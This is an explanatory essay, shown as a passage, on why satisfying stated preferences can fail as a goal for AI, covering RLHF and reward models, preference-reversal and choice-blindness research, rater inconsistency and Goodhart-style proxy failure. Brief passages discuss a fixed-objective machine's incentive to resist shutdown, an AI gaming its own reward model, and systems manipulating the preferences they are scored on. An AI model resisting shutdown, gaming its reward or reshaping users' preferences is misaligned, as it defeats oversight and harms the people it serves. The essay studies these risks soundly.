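# Why satisfying stated human preferences can fail as a goal for AI systems

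## Preferences as a theory of welfare and as a training signal

Preference satisfaction is the idea that the way to benefit people is to give them what they prefer, where a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists and moral philosophers use the idea as a theory of welfare, or how well a person's life goes for that person. AI developers use it as a training method. They ask people which of two answers they like better, then adjust a language model until it tends to write the kind of answer people chose.

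If a good life consists in getting what one prefers, a machine that learns people's preferences and acts on them ought to be good for those people. Critics in economics, philosophy and AI research dispute this inference. They point out that preferences shift with how people are asked about them, adapt to poor circumstances, sometimes harm the person who holds them, and can change under the influence of the system meant to satisfy them.

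### The theory of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families (Fumagalli 2025, *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*). Mental state theories hold that people are well off when they feel pleasure or happiness. Objective list theories hold that certain goods, such as health and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want them. The preference-satisfaction theory holds that people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. In the version that *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) describes, fulfilling a stronger desire brings a larger benefit, and the person can benefit without feeling anything. For example, a mother who wants her estranged son to recover from an illness benefits from his recovery even if she never hears of it.

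Economists arrived at this view largely because they needed something to measure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should study only how people rank things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, that argument made preference a basic notion of the social sciences. A. C. Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, still believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he proposed to measure them indirectly, by using money to measure people's desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness. For John Harsanyi, the final test of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

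Another argument for equating welfare with preference satisfaction, which Hausman reconstructs in *Philosophy of Economics*, rests on two assumptions common in economic models. The first is that people are self-interested, so they prefer A to B exactly when they believe A serves their interests better. The second is that they have perfect knowledge, so these beliefs are true. Together, the assumptions imply that a person prefers A to B if and only if A is better for that person. Opponents of paternalism like this result because it means that, by definition, nobody could do a person good by overruling that person's preferences. Hausman thinks the conclusion is false because both assumptions are false. People make sacrifices for others and for causes, and they hold mistaken beliefs about what will help them.

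Philosophers who accept the theory have other reasons. It is hard to see how anyone could benefit a woman by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. The theory also needs no official list of goods. Heathwood observes that friendship and knowledge look like universal goods because nearly everyone wants them; for the rare person with no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they bring no benefit as that they do. The theory appeals to an AI company because its users disagree about religion, family and politics, and giving each of them what he or she prefers spares it from having to say who is right.

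Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction but defend using preferences as evidence of welfare. They argue that if people seek their own benefit and judge it well, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. Sarch (2015) replies that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that no better evidence exists. An AI developer needs only the claim that preferences are good evidence of welfare in the situations where people use the system. If that claim is true, refuting the philosophical theory would not undermine the training method. Whether it is true is an empirical question, and the answer varies between situations.

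### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

A stated preference is one that a person reports, for example in a survey or by marking one answer as better than another. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what the person does. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, and they had reason not to, since a preference is a state of mind, a choice is an action, and people have preferences about things they will never get to choose.

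Survey answers and choices are each distorted in their own way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can treat a survey answer as a report of introspection or as another piece of behaviour, which a wish for privacy or status may have shaped. Choices reflect habit, tradition and moral commitment as well as self-interest, as the economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s. Tying preference more closely to choice therefore makes it a weaker guide to welfare. If a man spends his weekends nursing a difficult relative, for example, his choice is probably not evidence that the weekends are good for him.

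Idealised preferences are an attempt to repair the link between preferences and welfare. They are the preferences a person would have if better informed, more rational or more reflective. Heathwood gives the example of a man who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has developed an allergy to cherries. He wants the pie, but presumably wouldn't if he knew about the allergy. Clicks and ratings don't record idealised preferences, so someone must infer them.

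### From one comparison to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns stated preferences into a training signal. For example, a language model might write two answers to a user who asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A gives the legal deadline and a draft letter, while answer B is warmer, longer and vaguer. A paid rater reads both and picks A. The comparison records only that the rater picked A, not how strongly they preferred it or why.

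To turn many such verdicts into scores, developers use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assigns each answer a number r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends on the gap between the two numbers:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the chance, because the formula uses only the gap between them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and one answer is still chosen over the other when both are bad.

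The formula also models human error. It is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The parameter β sets how reliably people pick the option they value more, from random choice at zero to nearly perfect choice at high values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that real people err systematically, not at random around a true ranking. For instance, the way options are framed affects which one they choose. Random error averages out as a developer collects more comparisons, but systematic error does not.

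The next step is to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the standard method. The researchers removed the final layer of a language model and trained it to take a prompt and a response and return a single number. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. The larger loss leads to a larger correction to the scores. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

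Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the language model. The language model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. The score covers only the response, so it doesn't reflect whether the tenant got the deposit back.

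Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters apply criteria such as helpfulness or truthfulness to judge whether an answer is good of its kind. They are not normally end users saying what they want for themselves. A rater can correctly mark an answer as the more helpful of two even when the user would have been better off with neither.

### What developers add to human ratings

Comparisons by paid raters are now one of several inputs to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that developers also train on preferences generated by language models. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons. This simplifies the engineering, but the method still assumes that a reward function underlies people's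 choices.

Developers can train models to follow written specifications with methods such as Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticises its own draft answers against written principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers train the reward model on these judgments instead of human ones. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

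These additions limit the case against preferences, because a specification can depart from what users prefer, for example by having a grader mark down flattery that users enjoy. But preferences still influence training, since people rate answers directly and companies have reason to care which version their customers like. Objections to preference satisfaction therefore apply to a current system roughly in proportion to how much its training relies on ratings and approval.

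### Russell's three principles

The most careful statement of the preference-based aim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, restates its three principles for the design of beneficial machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
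2. At the outset, the machine does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from how people behave.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. His proposal is therefore very different from maximising thumbs-up ratings.

The second principle matters most because it can remove a machine's reason to resist being switched off. A machine with a fixed objective has such a reason, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. A machine that is unsure what people want can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is about to do something unwelcome. Russell and his collaborators model this as an assistance game between a person and a robot. In the basic version, only the person knows the payoff, but the robot's job is to maximise it. The robot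 starts with a probability distribution over possible payoffs and updates it by watching what the person does. The researchers show that, under certain assumptions, the robot never has a positive incentive to resist being switched off.

Ordinary RLHF lacks this feature. Russell observes that if no further evidence about the objective can arrive, the uncertainty averages out and the machine is back to pursuing a definite goal. This is what happens when a system maximises the score of a frozen reward model.

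He also acknowledges that his first principle has a weakness because human preferences can change. This raises a philosophical problem about how to decide for someone whose preferences change, and a practical one about how to avoid giving AI systems an incentive to make preferences easier to satisfy. He claims that social media algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably, but the support he cites is a magazine article he co-wrote, so the claim about real platforms needs better evidence. The problem with the principle does not depend on that evidence, because an instruction to realise human preferences does not specify whether the earlier or the later preferences count. If the later ones do, a system can succeed by changing them.

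### The argument and its premises

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentism" to refer to four theses, and they maintain that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. The first is that human behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent. The second is that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and that developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard. The third is that aligning an AI system with one person means maximising the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and the fourth is that aligning it with many people means maximising the satisfaction of their preferences in aggregate.

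How to add up the preferences of different people is a large subject of its own. The case of one person is the simpler one, and if preference satisfaction fails there, aggregation will not rescue it. For that case, the argument in favour runs as follows:

1. A person has preferences stable enough for a system to learn them and aim at them.
2. Those preferences, as the system measures them, track the person's welfare, so that an option which scores higher is generally better for the person.
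3. The system does not alter the preferences in the course of satisfying them.
4. Therefore, a system that maximises the satisfaction of the person's measured preferences makes the person's life go better.

Evidence that people reverse their rankings when a question is reworded counts against premise 1, as does the fact that people want different things at twenty and at fifty. Premise 2 faces more kinds of objection than the others. Hard optimisation can keep raising a score after it has stopped measuring what people want. People living in deprivation may come to want less, and a system may fully satisfy those preferences, even stable ones, while leaving them badly off. Addiction and present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate rewards, lead people to prefer what harms them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with people instead of advising them well, is another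 objection to premise 2, because it raises approval while making the advice worse. Premise 3 fails when a system scores higher by changing the preferences it is scored on, whether or not anyone intended it.

The premises are more secure for narrow tasks than for long-term advice. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost and the system's job ends with the task. When someone consults an assistant for years about health, money and marriage, their preferences have time to change and the assistant has many chances to change them.

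## Preferences that depend on how the question is asked

A system can learn what a person prefers only if the preference stays roughly the same however the question is asked. Psychologists have tested this since the late 1960s by presenting people with the same options in different ways. Economists, whose models assume stable rankings, have spent almost as long trying to eliminate the inconsistencies that psychologists found. Some have persisted, and others have shrunk.

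### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A preference reversal occurs when a person ranks two options one way by choosing between them and the opposite way by pricing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to produce it. One pair looked like this:

- Safe bet: a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
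- Big-prize bet: a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many plays. For the safe bet it is (0.99 × $4) − (0.01 × $1) = $3.95. For the big-prize bet it is (0.33 × $16) − (0.67 × $2) = $3.94, so the two differ by a cent.

Suppose a student chooses the safe bet over the big-prize bet because he is almost certain to win. About an hour later, the experimenter tells him he owns a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price he would accept for each. In the first experiment, students asked on average 7 cents less than expected value for safe bets and $3.56 more than expected value for big-prize bets. At those averages, he would ask $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the big-prize bet. He would then have put a higher price on the bet he turned down, even though neither bet had changed.

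Suppose someone values a big-prize bet at $7.50 and a safe bet at $3.88, but says he would rather play the safe bet. A trader could sell him the big-prize bet for $7.50, let him swap it for the safe bet, and then buy the safe bet from him for $3.88. He would have lost $3.62 and have no bet left, and by his own answers he should be willing to make the same trades again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three experiments:

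| Participants | Task | Safe bet chosen, big-prize bet priced higher | Big-prize bet chosen, safe bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Selling prices, imaginary play | 83% of safe-bet choices | 6% of big-prize choices |
| 66 students | Buying prices, imaginary play | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Selling prices, real play for money | 56% | 11% |

The 14 students in the last experiment had several chances to make their answers consistent. They practised, saw each item three times, were reminded of their earlier answers before giving the final one, and then played the bets. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of them and pressed them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after he had walked them through the money-losing trades. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt.

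Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets. The results of the second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, fit this account. Differences in the possible loss affected choices but had no such effect on prices, while differences in the possible win affected prices but did not affect choices.

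The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or confusion explained the result. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they wrote that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. But among people who chose the safe bet, 56 per cent reversed without real stakes and 70 per cent reversed with them. Later critics have questioned whether the stakes really made reversals more common, but they clearly did not eliminate them. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect outside student samples too, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, for losing bets as well as winning ones.

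### Frames and anchors

Framing is the effect on people's choices of describing the same outcome in different words. In the standard example, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152 students in this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of the 155 students in that group, 78 per cent chose the second programme.

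The experiment compares two groups, so it doesn't show that any individual's answers are contradictory. Researchers also dispute whether the descriptions mean the same thing. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and he found no framing effect when he wrote "exactly 200". Other researchers have since reported that the effect persists after such clarification. The basic result has replicated well. The Many Labs project, which reran a set of classic experiments on more than 6,000 people in 2013, found a clear framing effect about half as strong as the original.

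Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgments to shift toward a number they have just considered. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wines and a cordless keyboard, and had them write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might really have to pay. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet nearly everyone offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because people valued the products sensibly relative to one another but based the overall level of their offers on an irrelevant number.

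This finding has held up less well than framing effects have. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring when people priced ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List also found a much weaker effect than the original when they reran another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise. Many Labs confirmed that anchors strongly affect people's estimates of facts they don't know, such as the height of a mountain, but those estimates aren't evidence of what people want. It is safer to claim that arbitrary numbers can sometimes change the prices people name than that they generally triple them.

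### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of fifteen trials the experimenter secretly handed the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had picked a face they had turned down seconds earlier. Johansson and Hall named this choice blindness. People catch such manipulations more often when they involve moral and political opinions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that they detect between a third and a half of them.

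The follow-up experiments matter more for a theory of preference because a false report altered later choices. When Johansson and colleagues showed people the same faces again, those who had received the wrong photograph were more likely to choose it. Before the Swedish election of 2010, Hall and colleagues asked 162 voters about issues that divided the two main coalitions, secretly moved some of their answers towards the opposing side, and asked them to explain the altered answers. Voters noticed no more than 22 per cent of the changes, and some then shifted their stated voting intention in the direction of the false answers. The researchers did not observe how the participants voted.

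Studies of eye movements and pupil size, however, suggest that some people notice a swap without mentioning it, perhaps out of politeness towards the experimenter. A change in a person's later choice is harder to explain as politeness.

### Noise, bias and construction

A person's unstable answers could come about in three ways, and each has a different implication for a system that learns from them.

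The simplest explanation for varying answers is noise. The person has a fixed value v for an option, and each answer reflects v plus a random error. Over repeated questions, these errors should have no consistent direction and average out, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes.

If the explanation is bias, the person still has a fixed value v, but the method of asking adds a distortion b, so the answer is v + b plus random error. Selling prices, for example, would overstate the value of big-prize bets. Answers would then differ between methods in a predictable direction, and averaging a thousand answers to the same question would reduce the random error but leave b unchanged. If someone could measure b independently, they might be able to subtract it.

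If preferences are constructed, a person has no settled v for these options before being asked and assembles an answer from whatever the question brings to mind. An early answer should then influence later ones, and the effects should be largest for unfamiliar options. There would also be no reason to treat any one method of asking as undistorted.

Noise alone cannot explain preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person truly prefers one bet but makes random errors in both choosing and pricing. The model did not fit their data at any value of its main parameter. At the closest value, it predicted that the two kinds of mismatch between choice and price would be equally common, but in the first experiment one made up 42.5 per cent of all responses and the other 3.1 per cent. Students who reversed also reported preferences just as strong as those of students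 who didn't, which is evidence against the idea that they were indifferent and picked at random. Noise may still contribute, and Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a combination of response mode and noise.

It is harder to tell whether the method of asking distorts reports of a fixed preference (bias) or helps form the preference (construction), since both would make answers vary with the method. The choice-blindness follow-ups favour construction, because misreporting a fixed preference should not change what the person chooses next time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which treats preferences as something AI systems help to form, calls elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation". However, the research it reviews suggests that choosing changes later preferences mostly when the initial ones were weak or uncertain.

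When people construct a preference in response to a question, they draw on judgments and values they already hold. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate how attractive gambles were and also price them. In some conditions, the ratings fitted a rule that adds a person's sense of the probability to the value of the prize, while the prices fitted a rule that multiplies them. The underlying scales for probability and value were the same in both tasks, but people combined them differently. Likewise, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard preferences as arising from reasons and values. A person may hold fairly stable values, such as safety and ambition, but not settle how much of one to give up for the other until a question requires it.

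### Whether practice reveals a stable preference

Plott drew a more hopeful conclusion from the decades of research that followed his experiments with Grether. His 1996 discovered-preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need incentives, practice and feedback to discover them. A student pricing an unfamiliar gamble for the first time has had little chance to do so. The hypothesis predicts that anomalies will fade as people repeat a task and experience the results, and that people who started from different anchors will arrive at the same valuations.

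Good evidence supports the first prediction. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals, in markets and outside them. Reversals were common at the start of their auctions, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices.

List tested this at a sports-card show by giving each of 148 people one of two collectibles of similar value and offering to swap it for the other. If owning an item for a few minutes doesn't change how much people like it, about half should accept, since half would have received the one they liked less. About 45 per cent of professional dealers swapped, compared with about 23 per cent of ordinary visitors. People who are less attached to what they own may be more likely to become dealers, which could explain some of the gap. But List's follow-up of some of the same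 traders suggested that trading experience also explained part of it.

The evidence supports the second prediction less well. In repeated auctions, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids drifted towards the market price they had just seen, even though that price contained no information about what the item was worth to them. Ariely and his co-authors also found that bids converged within each group of bidders but stayed far apart between groups that had started from different anchors. A stable price can therefore come from people following each other, so its stability alone doesn't show that anyone has discovered a preference.

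Of these four effects, preference reversal has the strongest evidence. It persists with real money at stake, with careful instructions and among experienced gamblers, although repeated auctions reduce it. Framing effects are real but smaller than the first study suggested. Choice blindness has replicated across several kinds of judgment. The evidence is weakest for the effect of arbitrary anchors on prices.

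Plott's hypothesis is most plausible where people make the same decision often and feel the consequences, as card dealers and people who order groceries every week do. A paid rater who compares two answers about chemotherapy never learns what happened to the patient, and a person who asks an assistant whether to leave a marriage gets very little practice.

### How steady are ratings of AI answers?

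The most direct test of whether a preference is stable is to show people the same pair of answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had ten participants repeat comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6 per cent). The researchers then tested models only on pairs in which someone had judged one answer "much better".

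These figures would imply an error rate if random error explained all the disagreement between sessions. If a rater picks the wrong side with probability e each time, independently, the two sessions agree when both answers are right or both are wrong, so (1 − e)² + e² = 0.68, which gives e = 0.2. One label in five would be wrong, rising to about 29 per cent for the "slightly better" pairs. This estimate is rough, because the sample is small and the calculation ignores the option of rating two answers about the same. Random error at this rate would not be alarming, because a majority of five independent judgments would be right about 94 per cent of the time.

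People answer more consistently when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point on a five-point scale. But the task didn't require them to judge which answer was better.

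Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repetition in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people from many countries scored answers from different chatbots, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated nearly identical material twice. In about 20 per cent of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

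Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases in which the text was identical. They classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having an opinion, and 32 per cent as constructed preferences. These labels depend heavily on how the researchers read the content. For example, they classed a changed rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw nothing in a greeting to have a preference about. But PRISM participants often scored several chatbots' answers side by side, so a greeting could instead have lost points because another chatbot's greeting was friendlier.

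Their other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. When the same annotator rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 per cent. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls the maximum score of 100 and a close paraphrase 0.

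Rewording the instructions has a milder effect. According to *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), earlier research found that paraphrasing annotation guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

The order in which answers appear seems to affect people's preferences only a little. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human users with language models simulating them, and found that people had a mild bias towards answers further to the right. The simulated judges had a much larger bias towards answers on the left. They ranked the first of four positions best 33.8 per cent of the time and the last 15.0 per cent, when without bias each would have been ranked best 25 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with a model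 to get steadier judgments may therefore increase the bias from answer order.

Length is a stronger influence, though it is hard to say how much of it is bias. In *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of ranking first by 1.15, so 500 extra characters would roughly double the odds if that rate holds. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones. Longer answers often contain more useful information, so raters may be right to prefer them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which removing the influence of length from reward models made them worse at predicting human preferences, as one would expect if length is partly a sign of quality. It also notes that controlling for length substantially reorders chatbot rankings based on public votes. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026),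 the preferred answers to medical questions were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety.

Some of a reward model's preferences do not come from its raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people and reward models on pairs of answers that differed in one feature at a time. The models came closest to human judgment on structured formatting. They departed from it by more than 50 per cent on jargon and vagueness, preferring answers with these features far more than people did.

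### Annotators who defend the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether annotators show choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online workers each compared twenty pairs of AI answers and chose the better one. On four trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 18 of these 200 cases. One worker, who had picked an answer linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it claimed that Lucifer is a planet.

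The 91 per cent failure rate doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because nobody swaps answers in ordinary annotation. In about a third of the trials, the workers' written reasons matched the answer they had originally chosen, so some trace of the first judgment had survived. Workers clearly adopted the content of the swapped answer in 21 per cent of cases, and in another third or so they wrote something too vague to classify. The experiment shows that many raters are not firmly committed to their verdicts. Measuring how often they would reverse them unprompted requires repeat tests like the one in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

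### What unstable ratings do to a reward model

Defenders of current practice can accept most of this evidence. If an annotator prefers answer A in three contexts out of four, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such preferences is often reasonable, and that ratings are probably reliable where one answer is clearly better. But they object that a model treating variation in ratings as noise cannot distinguish a weak preference from no opinion or from a response to the question's wording. Developers could add parameters for individual annotators and items, but they would still have to decide which variation reflects what people care about.

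Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that less consistent annotators differ systematically from more consistent ones. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half rated harm about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Even so, a developer who decides which annotators count as reliable is also partly deciding how strict the model will be.

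A developer might not notice unstable labels. Wu trained reward models on a public set of about 160,000 comparisons after swapping some of the verdicts. With 10 per cent swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on fresh comparisons fell by less than one percentage point. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved only when 16 per cent were swapped for the smaller model and 33 per cent for the larger one. The damage was much worse when Wu swapped the closest calls, where people also contradict themselves most. But that test reversed every close call it targeted, whereas the repeat test implies errors in only roughly three in ten.

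At 50 per cent, the verdicts carried no information about anyone's preferences. The smaller reward model still scored every answer, and longer answers tended to get higher scores.

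## What happens when a measure of preference is optimised hard

A reward model's errors do little damage while developers use it only to compare ordinary answers. They do more damage during training, which pushes the language model towards whatever answers score highest, including those the reward model overrates. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. A proxy can track welfare well in everyday use and stop tracking it when a system is trained to maximise it, even if the preferences behind it never change.

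Suppose a feed divides ten units of a person's attention between engaging content, e, and useful content, u, and the platform measures only e. The true value to the person is √e + √u, so each additional unit of either kind helps less than the one before.

| Engaging content (e) | Useful content (u) | True value (√e + √u) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
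| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As e rises from 1 to 5, value rises with engagement, so anyone who checked the measure over that range would conclude that it worked. Beyond 5, engagement keeps rising but value falls, and the last unit moved reduces value by more than the previous four combined. A platform that maximises engagement leaves the person with a value of 3.16, when an even split would have given 4.47.

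### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton applied these to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

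Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores four points above average then has an expected true quality only two points above average, because a high score is partly luck. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality on average, though by less than the difference in scores, so noise of this kind can't explain why harder optimisation would make things worse.

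In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down outside it. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may score length highly, and a language model trained on those scores will write answers far longer than any the raters saw. Gao and colleagues observed optimised models writing very long answers where short ones would have been better. The attention example is also a case of extremal Goodhart.

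Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause. For example, if length is used to measure the quality of an answer, extra information increases both, but padding lengthens the answer without improving it.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure on purpose, as when a seller buys five-star reviews because shoppers sort by rating. A capable AI system could similarly game its own reward model. Gao and colleagues thought the models they tested were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones.

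### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about proxies that omit something people value. In its model, a state of the world has several attributes, and a person's utility rises continuously with each of them. Resources are limited, so some combinations of attributes are impossible. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with some attributes but ignores at least one, and the robot maximises the proxy.

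If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled. In the attention example, useful content falls to zero.

Zero useful content is bad but not ruinous, since attention cannot go below zero. The main theorem covers cases in which the loss has no limit. Choose any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually bring the person down to that level or below it, whichever attributes the proxy includes, under two conditions:

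1. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than that level.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general. It holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums over separate attributes, each extra unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed positive amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Many goods plausibly fit this description. The second condition is harder to judge because it depends on how bad things can get. An omitted attribute, such as trust within a community, might be able to fall very low.

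Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Community well-being is the hardest to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes they could have chosen. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that the pattern is possible.

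The theorem also assumes that nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, gains on the proxy can be real gains. A person who can replace the proxy frequently can also get steady improvement by naming the attributes that matter most each time. This works only if the robot does not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react.

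### Proxies that weigh everything wrongly

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from the philosopher Sven Neth that the theorem covers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy might include everything people care about but give some things too much weight relative to others. In the attention example, a platform that maximised 3√e + √u would count both kinds of content but give engagement three times its proper weight. It would choose nine units of engaging content and one of useful content, for a true value of 4.00. That is much better than the 3.16 it would get by leaving useful content out.

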